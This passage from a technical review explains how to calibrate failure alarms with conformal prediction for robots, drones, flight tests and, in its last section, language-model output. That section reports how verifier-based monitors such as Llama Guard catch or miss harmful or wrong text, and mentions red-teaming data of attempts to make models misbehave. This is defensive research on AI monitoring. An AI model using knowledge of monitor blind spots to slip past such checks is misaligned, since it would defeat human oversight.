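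Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, object that uncertainty measures how confident the model is in its forecast, not whether the robot's movement was normal. Their model learns to turn random noise into the camera view that should follow a given action. To score a movement, they run this process backwards from the view that actually followed. The further the result lies from the centre of the noise distribution, the more unusual the movement. In tests with 320 failures across four surgical tasks, this score detected 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms, using the robot's wrist camera. It detected more failures than other scores computed from the same world model, so the choice of score matters even with the same model. Results also varied with retraining, averaging 93.4% detection and 4.7% false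 alarms over four training runs.

Both teams calibrated on successful runs, so they limited false alarms and measured detection rates without guaranteeing them. Calibrating the same scores on a few dozen failures would limit missed failures instead, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on whether failures look unusual. In one test, Ward and colleagues caused failures by recolouring the object the robot had to push or by reducing its friction, and both changes are easy for a model trained on normal runs to detect. But an opaque bottle filled with rice looks exactly like an empty one until the rice comes out, so its appearance gives no earlier warning.

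### Learning a score from a few dozen failures

Feldman and colleagues address a harder case, with no simulator, no trained classifier and perhaps no written definition of "unsafe". A person watches recorded or simulated runs of a robot and stops any run that looks dangerous. The robot's state at that moment, such as its position, tilt and velocity, becomes an unsafe example. The alarm reproduces the labeller's judgement, so someone who stops runs early gets an alarm that sounds early. If two people label the runs, they suggest building a separate alarm from each person's labels and checking how well each alarm covers the other person's unsafe states. If the labellers disagree, a system that alerts when either alarm sounds satisfies both.

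The score compares a new state $x$ with past states:

$$s(x) = \min_{i}\, d(x_i, x) \;-\; \min_{j}\, d(y_j, x),$$

where $x_i$ are the past unsafe states, $y_j$ are states from safe runs, and $d$ is a distance. The score is low when the new state is close to a past failure and far from anything known to be safe. With squared distances, it approximates the logarithm of the ideal ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if each past example stands for a small cloud of similar states.

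The unsafe states are now used both to define the score and to set the threshold. The usual solution is *split conformal prediction*, which builds the score from some examples and calibrates on the rest, as in all the driving and grasping tests. With only 25 failures, splitting them weakens the guarantee. If 15 are used for the score and ten for the threshold, the lowest miss rate that the threshold can guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%, compared with 1/26, or 3.8%, if all 25 are used for the threshold.

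The same unsafe examples can't simply be used both to compute the score and to set the threshold. Each example would be its own nearest neighbour, so its distance to the nearest unsafe example would be zero. The threshold would then also be zero, and the alarm would miss every new failure that didn't exactly repeat an old one.

*Full conformal prediction* reuses the examples without this problem. It provisionally adds the new case to the unsafe examples and gives each of the $N+1$ cases the score it would get from a model built on the other $N$. All the cases are treated the same way, so if the new case is unsafe, its score is equally likely to take any rank. With most classifiers this takes a lot of computing time, because the alarm would have to train $N+1$ models for every new state. Feldman and colleagues prove that nearest neighbours need only one calculation, done in advance.

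Their theorem starts from the leave-one-out distances, the distance from each unsafe example to the nearest *other* unsafe example:

$$\alpha_i = \min_{j\neq i} d(x_j, x_i), \qquad r = \alpha_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon^*) \rceil.$$

If the unsafe states are independent draws from one distribution and $k$ is at most $N$, a new unsafe state $x_{N+1}$ from the same distribution satisfies

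$$\Pr\Big(\min_i d(x_i, x_{N+1}) \le r\Big) \ge 1-\varepsilon^*.$$

The proof compares $\alpha_i$ with the score that full conformal prediction would use. Adding the new state to the set either leaves example $i$'s nearest neighbour unchanged or makes the new state its nearest neighbour, so example $i$'s score becomes $s_i = \min\{\alpha_i,\, d(x_{N+1}, x_i)\} \le \alpha_i$. By the rank argument, the new state's score is at or below the $k$-th smallest $s_i$ with probability at least $k/(N+1)$. Replacing each $s_i$ with $\alpha_i$ can't lower the threshold, so the alarm sounds at least as often.

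The theorem allows $d$ to be almost any measure of dissimilarity, even one that is asymmetric or takes negative values, so $d$ can include the distance to the nearest safe state. The team subtracts this distance from each leave-one-out distance and uses the same formula for $k$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone flies across a room and an observer has stopped nine runs. The safe runs supply states at 3.9, 4.4, 5.0, 8.7 and 9.5 metres from the left wall. The distances are not squared.

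| Unsafe position | Distance to nearest other unsafe state | Distance to nearest safe state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | −2.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | −2.3 |
| 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 6.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 6.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| 7.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

For a 20% miss target, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest difference, −0.6. A drone at 6.7 metres is 0.4 metres from the nearest unsafe state and 1.7 metres from the nearest safe one. Its score is 0.4 − 1.7 = −1.3, so the alert sounds. At 5.7 metres the score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is above the threshold, so the alert does not sound. With a 10% target the threshold would be −0.2, and the alert would sound at 5.7 metres too.

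The safe states make the alarm more precise where safe and unsafe states meet. Without them, the threshold would be the eighth-smallest number in the second column, 0.6 metres, and the alarm would sound up to 3.5 metres from the wall, close to the safe state at 3.9. With them, it stops sounding at 3.1 metres. But they make the alarm less precise at the left wall, where the observer saw no safe runs. The alarm sounds all the way to that wall when it uses the safe states, and stops at 0.4 metres when it doesn't.

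Raising the threshold from $s_{(k)}$ to $\alpha_{(k)}$ costs some extra false alarms, and Feldman and colleagues also limit how many misses it can remove. If no distances tie, the average miss rate for the score with safe states is at least

$$\varepsilon^* - \frac{1}{N+1} - \frac{1}{N}.$$

With 25 unsafe examples and a 20% target, the average lies between 12.2% and 20%. In a simulation with 1,000 fresh data sets, the average fell within these bounds, and the rates for individual data sets were generally near the target.

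### The quadcopter tests

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter whose planning software had no information about four obstacles in the room, so it crashed in 52% of runs. The quadcopter's state consisted of nine numbers for position, orientation and velocity. They collected 25 crashes and the safe runs that occurred in the meantime, built an alarm, and tested it on 500 new runs. They repeated all of this 20 times.

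With the combined score, the share of runs that ended in a crash without an alert stayed within the limit for every target tested. This was also true of two simpler scores, one using only the distance to past crashes and the other only the distance to safe states. The combined score gave the fewest false alarms. The score based only on safe states did badly because a new run could start far from any recorded safe run and set off an alert without being in danger.

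They also compared it with three standard classifiers: a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting), a support-vector machine and a neural network. They trained each one with and without extra weight for the rarer class, using 15 crashes for training and ten for calibration. The random forest with extra weight did about as well as nearest neighbours, and the others did worse. The classifiers learned from 15 crashes and the nearest-neighbour score from 25, so the comparison doesn't show which score would be better with equal data. But the forest's result shows that holding out examples for calibration needn't make a classifier much worse than nearest neighbours. Feldman and colleagues say that nearest neighbours won't always beat standard classifiers. They prefer nearest neighbours here because the method has no settings to tune and produces an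 explicit region that a planner can avoid. With squared distances, that region is a union of polyhedra, one for each crash.

Distances between raw images are less meaningful than distances between positions, so in a second test the researchers compared ways to compress images before measuring distances. One of them watched 200 simulated flights in which a camera-guided quadcopter had to fly through a gate, and stopped 45. The team reduced each image from 7,500 numbers to 400 in four different ways. Principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of pixels that vary most, and a nonlinear version of it gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and a neural network trained on the same flights. All four methods met the target miss rate on average. Each alarm used 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, which left only 15 unsafe flights to test it, although averaging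 over 20 splits helps. The ranking could well change with more data, as the researchers say.

### Simulator, classifier or nearest neighbours

Before choosing a method, a team should check whether its sensors can detect the danger. In the rice experiment, adding a touch sensor halved the false alarms at the same miss target, which no choice of threshold could have done for the camera-only model. A quick check is to compare the scores of situations that look alike but end differently, like the filled and empty bottles.

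A simulator is usually the best choice when danger depends on a quantity that someone can already forecast, such as the gap between two cars. It learns from ordinary driving, which leaves every unsafe example for calibration. It also adapts easily to a new safety limit. If a regulator raises the minimum gap from two metres to three, the team only has to relabel its recordings and recalculate the threshold, whereas a classifier trained to recognise gaps under two metres would probably need retraining.

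A trained classifier makes more sense when the outcome is hard to simulate but somebody has already trained a network on similar cases, as with grasping or with the verifier models that score the output of language models. Training one from scratch is harder to justify with few failures. A team with 40 unsafe examples and a 5% miss target has to keep at least 19 for calibration, which leaves at most 21 for training. The random forest worked with 15, but on a state of only nine numbers. With several hundred failures, a team can hold some out and still have enough for training. A classifier can then learn which measurements matter, whereas nearest neighbours weights them by whatever scale the team picked.

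Nearest neighbours suits a team that has a few dozen failures and a compact description of each situation, when people can recognise the danger more easily than they can define it. Its weak point is the distance measure, because if a state mixes metres with metres per second, the team must decide how much speed counts the same as one metre. A poor choice adds false alarms but doesn't endanger the miss limit. The method also ties the alarm to the places where the failures happened, unless the team describes each state relative to the robot.

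World models are worth considering when a camera is the main sensor and there are many recordings of normal operation. However, *Foresight* (2026), which trains a failure detector on a world model's predicted states, lists heavy computation and delay as a key limitation, especially for robots that must react quickly.

If two scores still look equally promising, the team can compare them on failures it caused on purpose and save the natural ones for calibration. Huang and colleagues' surgical tests included 230 induced failures and 90 natural ones, which would allow this. Induced failures may differ from natural ones, so the team could pick the worse score. It would then get some extra false alarms, but the miss limit would still hold because the natural failures were not used to choose the score.

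## Raising the alert in time during a run

A robot or a car computes a new safety score many times a second, and each score can set off the alarm. A threshold that works for a single check can therefore give far too many false alarms over a whole run. Timing also matters, because a warning is useful only if someone still has time to act on it.

### One number per run

Suppose a monitor checks a robot 50 times during a run, and each check of a safe run has a 5% chance of setting off an alert. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run would be

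$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Real checks aren't independent, because a score usually resembles the one just before it. If the score never changed during a run, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5%. A designer who knows only the false alarm rate per check can't tell where the rate per run will fall between these figures.

Dividing the limit by the number of checks, as in *What Can Be Enforced?*, would also work here. But with 50 checks, a 5% limit per run becomes 0.1% per check, which requires 999 safe runs for calibration. The per-check limit is also stricter than necessary when successive scores are similar.

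Reducing each run to one number, its lowest safety score, is much less demanding. An alarm with a constant threshold sounds during a run exactly when the run's lowest score is at or below the threshold, so the designer can rank runs instead of moments. With 19 safe runs and the threshold set at the lowest score among them, a new safe run has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, whether it contains 50 checks or 5,000. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove this limit on false alarms for robot monitors in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*.

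Whole runs must be exchangeable, including in their length. If the calibration runs lasted one minute and the robot now works for ten minutes at a time, its score has many more chances to dip below the alert threshold. The false alarm limit applies per run, so a robot that completes 200 safe runs a day at a 5% limit could still give ten false alarms a day.

Repeated checks make misses less likely, because an alarm misses an unsafe run only if it stays silent at every check. But an alarm that sounds at random in 5% of checks would sound at least once in 92% of runs with 50 checks, whether the runs are safe or unsafe. A high detection rate over long runs is therefore weak evidence that an alarm works unless the false-alarm rate is also measured over whole runs.

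### A miss limit for the whole run

Feldman and colleagues use this effect to limit misses over a whole run with a threshold that they calibrate on single states. Each run in their quadcopter tests stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, so the unsafe examples they calibrate on are the last states of unsafe runs. Their theorem is that, for a target miss rate $\varepsilon^*$,

$$\Pr(\text{no alert at any step} \mid \text{the run becomes unsafe}) \le \varepsilon^*.$$

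The proof has two steps:

1. If the alarm is silent throughout a run, it is silent at the last state. The first event can't be more likely than the second.
2. The last state of a new unsafe run comes from the same distribution as the last states in the calibration set. The threshold therefore misses it with probability at most $\varepsilon^*$.

The states within a run depend heavily on one another, but the proof uses only one state from each run. This lets Feldman and colleagues avoid conformal methods for time series, which they say give somewhat weaker results.

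The quadcopter's crash rate is 52%, so an operator who wants unannounced crashes in at most 5% of all runs needs a miss limit of 9.6% (5% divided by 52%). The 52% is an estimate, and Feldman and colleagues suggest that a cautious operator replace it with an upper bound.

There is no matching theorem for false alarms. The rule sets the threshold using one state from each unsafe run, but it checks every state of a safe run against that threshold.

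The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an alert comes in time. Its first step counts an alert at the last state as a success, so an alarm that sounds as the quadcopter hits the wall satisfies the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues suggest dealing with this when labelling the data, either by having the observer stop a run when a crash looks imminent or by later marking as unsafe the state several steps before the failure in the recording.

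### Calibrating for a fixed lead time

Marking an earlier state gives a guarantee on lead time if everyone marks it by the same rule. Let $T$ be the moment a run becomes unsafe and $L$ the lead time a person needs. The designer calibrates on the scores at time $T-L$. If a new unsafe run has had no alert by $T-L$, then the alarm did not go off at $T-L$, which has probability at most $\varepsilon^*$ by the same two steps.

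Some runs may fail before $L$ has passed and so have no score at $T-L$. Dropping them from the calibration set would leave such failures outside the guarantee. The designer can include them by giving each an infinitely high safety score, so that it counts as a miss. With 19 unsafe runs and a 5% target, a single run like this makes the alarm sound all the time. This is right because the data then can't support a timely warning at that miss rate.

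In the flight-testing monitor, Feldman and colleagues set $L$ to 0.25 seconds. The aircraft's handling is only partly known in such tests, so the simulation varied it from flight to flight. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight is unsafe once the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. At each check, the monitor goes through four steps:

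1. It takes the last three readings of six quantities, including the roll rate, the yaw rate and the sideways acceleration.
2. A linear formula predicts the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The nearest-neighbour score compares this prediction with predictions from past flights. The unsafe examples are the predictions made 0.25 seconds before each failure.
4. The monitor converts the score to a conformal p-value and alerts the pilot if it reaches the target miss rate.

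As with any surrogate score, a poor prediction doesn't invalidate the limit on the miss rate. The researchers fitted the formula to safe flights only, so the unsafe flights remain valid for calibration.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, with 50 unsafe flights each time, and tested it on 500 flights. The share of unsafe flights with no alert by the deadline stayed within the target. They also calibrated four other scores in the same way. The monitor gave fewer false alarms than a version without the prediction, a version that replaced the prediction with principal component analysis, and a score based on the current sideways acceleration. It did not beat the predicted sideways acceleration alone, although that score slightly exceeded its target for missed alerts. Feldman and colleagues attribute the excess to averaging over a limited number of trials.

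A designer who can calculate the safety quantity should therefore try forecasting it directly before adding a classifier. The nearest-neighbour step is more useful when nobody can check safety in flight, for instance because the check requires a slow analysis of airframe loads.

A quarter of a second is very little warning. Many people need about that long just to press a button when an expected light comes on, and a pilot also has to move the controls and wait for the aircraft to respond. The simulated pilot's inputs followed a fixed script, so this didn't test whether anyone could act on the alert. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and want to add models of how pilots react.

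### Using every score before the deadline

The flight monitor calibrates on the score at one instant, but any alert before the deadline would be early enough. If the score is fixed in advance, the designer can instead calibrate on the lowest score in each unsafe run up to time $T-L$. A run then gets no timely alert exactly when this lowest score is above the threshold, so the ranking argument gives the same miss limit, usually with a lower threshold.

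For example, suppose a team has nine unsafe drives and wants a one-second lead time with a 10% miss target. One second before the failure, the highest of the nine forecast clearances is 5.2 metres, so calibrating on that instant sets the threshold at 5.2 metres. But the forecast in that drive had dipped to 2.9 metres two seconds earlier, when an alert would have been in time. If every drive's lowest forecast at least one second before the failure is 3.3 metres or less, the threshold can drop to 3.3 metres under the same 10% limit. Safe drives whose lowest forecast is between 3.3 and 5.2 metres then no longer set off the alarm.

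This method also counts a dip in the safety score as a warning when the dip had nothing to do with the failure. That is harmless if every alert ends the run, because the failure then never happens. But if a driver can dismiss the alert and carry on, a warning from ten minutes earlier is of little use. The team can avoid this problem by counting only scores from a set period before the deadline, such as the last ten seconds.

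Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, also let the user choose the lead time. Their warning component can be added to any policy (the trained program that chooses a robot's actions). They prove that the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below a limit the user sets, as long as calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable.

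They also trained the component to keep false alarms low. In simulated systems small enough that they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the trained component came close to it. They then tested the training method on more complex simulations, including a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually.

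Some failures can't be foreseen with any safety score, which limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. Suppose half of a drone's crashes come from gusts that arrive in the last second, and until then those flights look just like safe ones. If an alarm must give one second of warning and miss at most 5% of all crashes, it can miss at most 10% of the gust crashes. It must therefore sound before the gust in at least 90% of those flights, and so in about 90% of the safe flights that look the same. With a half-second lead time, the alarm might be able to use the first signs of the gust. A team should plot the false-alarm rate against the lead time before promising either.

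### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold doesn't account for normal changes in the score during a run. For example, a robot's score may normally drop while it grasps a cup and recover once it is carrying the cup. The lowest scores in successful runs then come from the grasp, and a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms there will miss trouble while the robot is carrying the cup.

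A *functional conformal band* is a threshold that follows the score's usual course during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds one from successful runs. Its procedure is given below, with the sign changed so that low scores mean danger.

1. Extend all the runs to the same length by repeating each run's final score. Put 30% of the runs in group A and 70% in group B.
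2. For each time step $t$, compute the mean score $\mu_t$ of the runs in group A.
3. For each step, compute a spread $\sigma_t$, the largest distance from the mean among the runs in group A. Leave out the runs that stray furthest from the mean, so that a few odd ones don't widen the whole band.
4. For each run $j$ in group B, find its largest drop below the mean, measured in units of the spread:

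$$D_j = \max_t \frac{\mu_t - s_t^{(j)}}{\sigma_t}.$$

5. Let $N_B$ be the number of runs in group B and $\alpha$ the false-alarm limit. Take $h$ as the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N_B+1) \rceil$-th smallest of the $D_j$.
6. Set the threshold at step $t$ to $\mu_t - h\,\sigma_t$, and alert the first time the score is at or below it.

The false-alarm limit follows from the same rank argument as for a constant threshold, except that the number for each run is now its largest scaled drop. A new successful run sets off the alarm exactly when its largest scaled drop is at least $h$, which has probability at most $\alpha$ if no values tie. We can't use group A to set $h$, because the mean and the spread were fitted to its runs.

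In an invented example, group B has 19 runs and the limit is 5%. The largest scaled drop in those runs is 1.4, so $h = 1.4$. Their lowest score is 0.35, which occurred during a grasp.

| | Reaching | Grasping | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spread | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Band threshold | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Constant threshold | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the cup starts to slip while the robot carries it and the score falls to 0.70, the band triggers the alarm at once, whereas the constant threshold triggers it only when the score reaches 0.35. During a grasp, the band allows slightly lower scores than the constant threshold does. Both have the same 5% limit on false alarms, but the band is more sensitive because it is based on the normal scores for each stage.

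The band needs more data than a constant threshold because the runs in group A don't count towards the limit. With 20 successful runs, a constant threshold can support a limit as low as 4.8%, but a band with 14 runs in group B can support one no lower than 6.7%. The band also depends on elapsed time. If a robot begins its grasp late, it will still be grasping when the band is set for carrying, so its normal dip in score looks like a sign of a problem. If such delays are common in the calibration runs, they widen the band until it has little advantage over a constant threshold.

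### How early robot monitors detect failures

Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold in FIPER, a monitor for robots that learned tasks by imitating people. FIPER uses two warning signs. The first is unfamiliar camera images. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained one neural network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on images from successful runs, and the copy becomes less accurate on unfamiliar images. The second sign is indecision, measured by how widely the policy's possible next movements scatter when it generates many of them from the same images. FIPER sums each measure over a window of recent steps and sounds the alarm only when both sums pass their thresholds.

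The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. They averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alert, as a share of the longest run | Limit on false alarms per run |
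|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |

The band caught more failures than the constant threshold, but it raised slightly more false alarms and was no faster. FIPER's headline results come from the last row, which sets the threshold separately at each step. This method does not correct for repeated checks, so the alarm sounds earlier and more often, and more than a third of successful runs get a false alarm. The false alarm rate ranged from 7% for the chair, which had only 20 test runs, to 56% for a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place.

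Römer and colleagues combine accuracy and speed in one score. They give an alert on a failed run less credit the later it comes, then average the mean credit across failed runs with the share of successful runs that get no alert. An alarm that always sounds at the first step would score 0.5, as would one that never sounds. The separate thresholds score 0.65, the band 0.62 and the constant threshold 0.61, so keeping the guarantee lowers the score only slightly.

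Even the two thresholds with guarantees gave more false alarms than their limits allow. Those limits hold only for successful runs like those in the calibration set, but in most test runs the researchers had changed the objects or their starting positions. They also calibrated on the same runs they had used to train the unfamiliarity measure, which they acknowledge the proof doesn't strictly allow.

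Requiring both warning signs preserves the false-alarm limit, because a false alarm from the pair is also a false alarm from each sign alone. If either sign can raise the alarm, the two limits add up. With constant thresholds, this either-sign rule caught 93% of failures, on average at 20% of the length of the longest run, but it gave false alarms in 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues recommend it where a failure could injure someone. If a designer limits misses instead, the either-sign rule preserves the limit, and requiring both signs adds the two limits together.

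The alert times in the table cover only the failures that the monitor caught and count from the start of the run, so they don't show whether the alert came before the robot's mistake. A stuck robot may keep trying until its time runs out, so a monitor can detect failure simply because the run has lasted too long. Römer and colleagues found this with scores summed over the entire run, which worked much better on tasks where failed runs were far longer than successful ones. Summing over a recent window avoids the problem. A single-step score reacts slightly sooner than a windowed one, but in their tests it flagged most of the successful runs.

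### Measuring alerts against the start of the failure

Park and colleagues compared alert times with the moment each failure began. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the most alarming moment of a failed run to score worse than the most alarming moment of a successful one. This is sensible because calibration over whole runs depends on those moments. A second part of the training finds the sharpest change in a failed run's score and pushes the scores after it to be worse, on average, than those before it.

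Tests of the monitor used ten simulated household tasks and two robot policies, OpenVLA and π₀. The results below are balanced accuracies (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alert), averaged over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%.

| Threshold | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π₀, familiar tasks | π₀, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
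| Fixed at 0.5 without calibration | 85.9% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| Constant, calibrated | 85.0% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| Band | 85.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

The band made almost no difference for OpenVLA but improved the results for π₀ by 16 to 19 percentage points compared with the calibrated constant threshold. The researchers suggest that the band adapts better to the way scores vary between policies. The size of the gain for π₀ is uncertain because each figure is an average over only three random divisions of the tasks, and the constant threshold's results had a standard deviation of eight to ten points. Balanced accuracy also does not show the balance between missed detections and false alarms. A figure of 85% could mean 90% detection with 20% false alarms, or 75% detection with 5% false alarms.

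To find when each failure began, Park and colleagues had a multimodal language model, GPT-5.2, mark the first irreversible mistake in every video. On average, the alerts for detected failures came before that mark by 2% to 8% of the run's length. The strongest competing monitor's alerts came after the mark in three of the four settings, by as much as 27% of the run's length.

The competing monitor's alerts were clearly late, but Hide-and-Seek's small lead is less certain. Four people checked the marks on 76 failed runs and agreed with 90.7% of them, but they were told to accept small differences in timing, and an average lead of 2% could easily be within that tolerance. An average also doesn't show how many alerts came too late. Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter measure in their robot tests, counting a failure as caught only if the alert came by the time the failure began.

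Computing the score also uses up lead time. Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with a vision-language model that judged the video as it came in. The model took 2.3 seconds per check and reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second and reached 84%. If a cup takes one second to slip from the gripper, a monitor that needs 2.3 seconds can't warn anyone in time, however accurate it is. A team should add the computing time to the lead time before calibrating.

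An early score can also help the robot avoid the failure. When π₀ generated several movements and carried out the one that Hide-and-Seek rated safest, its success rate on the test tasks rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. Choosing movements this way changes the robot's runs, though, so a team would have to recalibrate the alarm on the new runs.

### A band that limits misses

Both robot studies set their bands from successful runs, which limits false alarms but not misses. A team with recordings of failures can limit misses by changing how it picks the width $h$. It keeps the mean $\mu_t$ and the spread $\sigma_t$ from the successful runs and computes the largest scaled drop up to the deadline $T-L$ in each of $M$ failed runs. It then sets $h$ to the $j$-th smallest of these drops, where $j = \lfloor \varepsilon^*(M+1) \rfloor$. With 39 failures and a 5% target, $h$ is the second-smallest drop. A new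 failed run gets no timely alert only if its largest drop is below $h$, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon^*$. This is the order-statistic rule with the largest drop in place of the surrogate score and the direction reversed.

The team can compare this width with the one from its successful runs. In the cup example, a false-alarm limit of 5% required a width of at least 1.4. If the failures give a width of 2.0, the band can be wide enough to avoid false alarms in most successful runs and still catch most failures in time. If they give 0.6, the score doesn't separate the two kinds of run well enough at that lead time. The team then has to find a better score, accept more false alarms or misses, or shorten the lead time. A team that wants a formal guarantee on both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate can test candidate widths with Learn then Test.

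## Alarms for language models and software agents

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a monitor can check the text as it appears and stop the model partway. The surrogate score usually comes from a *verifier*, a second model that estimates the probability that the text so far is correct or harmless. The true outcome is harder to establish than in driving because no instrument measures whether an answer is harmful. A person or another model has to label the text safe or unsafe.

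*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows that an alert threshold may need calibration even when the verifier's score is a correct probability of success. Alerting whenever the score is 1% or lower can produce far more than 1% false alarms. In the paper's example, scaled up to 10,000 runs, the verifier gives 9,900 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. About 50 runs succeed in each group. The alert sounds for every run in the first group, so about half of all the successful runs trigger false alarms.

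### One threshold on a verifier's score

Schirmer and colleagues tested a very simple monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound. Their main tests limited false alarms, so they calibrated on safe texts, and only the lowest score in each text mattered.

One test used MATH, a collection of competition math problems, and counted a solution as "unsafe" if its final answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The verifier was a process reward model, a network trained to judge each step of a solution. Another model, o3-mini, labeled each final answer by comparing it with the known solution.

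The other two tests concerned harmful content. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, rated by how well each attack succeeded. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored these conversations after every turn. For FineHarm, which contains single exchanges, the verifier was a small model trained on the same dataset to detect harm token by token (a word or part of a word at a time).

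Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with Sadhuka and colleagues' e-valuator, which combines the scores from all steps so far. *Power* is the share of unsafe texts that a monitor catches. *Delay* is the share of the text already written when the alert sounds.

| | MATH | Red Teaming | FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms within the limit | Yes, except for one version of the e-valuator on Mistral at 5% and 10% | Yes | Yes |
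| Highest power within the limit | Similar for both methods | E-valuator | Single threshold |
| Earliest alerts | Single threshold | Single threshold | Single threshold |

On MATH, the single threshold caught wrong solutions after about half of the text, and the e-valuator caught them much later. This comparison somewhat favours the single threshold, because the average delay includes only the wrong solutions each method caught. If two monitors catch the same 50 errors at the halfway point and one also catches 20 more at the end, that monitor's average delay rises from 50% to 64%, although it is just as fast on the errors both catch.

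The verifier mattered more than the method. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the Red Teaming data, where Llama Guard had no special training for the task. Power in real use will probably be lower than on FineHarm, since few teams have a verifier trained on data that match their traffic so closely.

A verifier also costs money to run because it is a second model. Schirmer and colleagues therefore tried a score that needs no second model, the probability that the writing model gave to the least likely token it wrote in each step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the process reward model caught over 90%. A random alarm would catch about 30%.

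### Limiting missed errors

An appendix to the same paper reverses the method by calibrating on unsafe texts. The designer finds the lowest verifier score in each wrong solution, then sets the threshold from these scores using the same rule as for a car's forecast clearances.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this only on MATH. Both calibration methods kept the miss rate within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms, and more for Claude than for Mistral. They relate the difference to Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but that share can't directly raise the false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of correct solutions that are flagged.

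A likelier reason is that Claude's mistakes are harder to spot. If a wrong solution looks convincing at every step, its lowest score is high, which raises the threshold. Claude also makes fewer mistakes to calibrate on. A set of 500 problems would give about 50 wrong solutions from Claude and 370 from Mistral, so the confidence bound has to be more conservative for Claude. A team that upgrades its model but keeps the same verifier and miss limit may therefore get more false alarms.

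As with robots, an alert at the end still counts as a detection. A team that shows text to users as the model generates it should therefore calibrate on the lowest score before a deadline, or hold back the text until the check is complete.

### Accumulating evidence over several steps

A single threshold uses only the worst moment of a run. Sadhuka and colleagues use the whole sequence of scores $s_1,\dots,s_t$ and compute an evidence ratio after each step:

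$$M_t = \frac{\text{probability of } s_1,\dots,s_t \text{ if the run will fail}}{\text{probability of } s_1,\dots,s_t \text{ if the run will succeed}}.$$

Here a high value means danger, and the alarm sounds when the ratio gets large enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier marks each step as either fine or doubtful. Steps are doubtful 10% of the time in successful runs and 40% of the time in failing ones, independently of one another. Each doubtful step multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 (40% divided by 10%), and each fine step multiplies it by two thirds (60% divided by 90%). By Ville's inequality, the ratio reaches 20 in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they are, so setting the alarm at 20 limits false alarms to that rate.

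In runs of ten steps, this alarm catches 64% of failures and gives false alarms in 1.8% of successful runs. An alarm that uses a single threshold on the same marks can either sound at the first doubtful step or never sound. Sounding at the first doubtful step gives false alarms in 65% of successful runs.

Nobody knows the two probabilities for a real verifier, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. For each step $t$, they train a simple classifier on past runs to predict the chance of success $\hat g_t$ from the scores so far. If $\hat\pi$ is the share of past runs that succeeded, then

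$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

Ville's inequality doesn't cover errors in this estimate, and the version of the e-valuator that relies on the inequality exceeded its false alarm limit in Schirmer and colleagues' test. Another version takes the highest ratio from each successful run in a separate calibration set and picks the threshold with the binomial calculation for high-probability guarantees. To keep false alarms at 5% on average, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a rate of at most 4.5% and accept a 0.5% chance that the threshold gives a higher one. This takes at least 116 successful runs, compared with 19 for the plain conformal rule, plus the runs used to train the classifiers.

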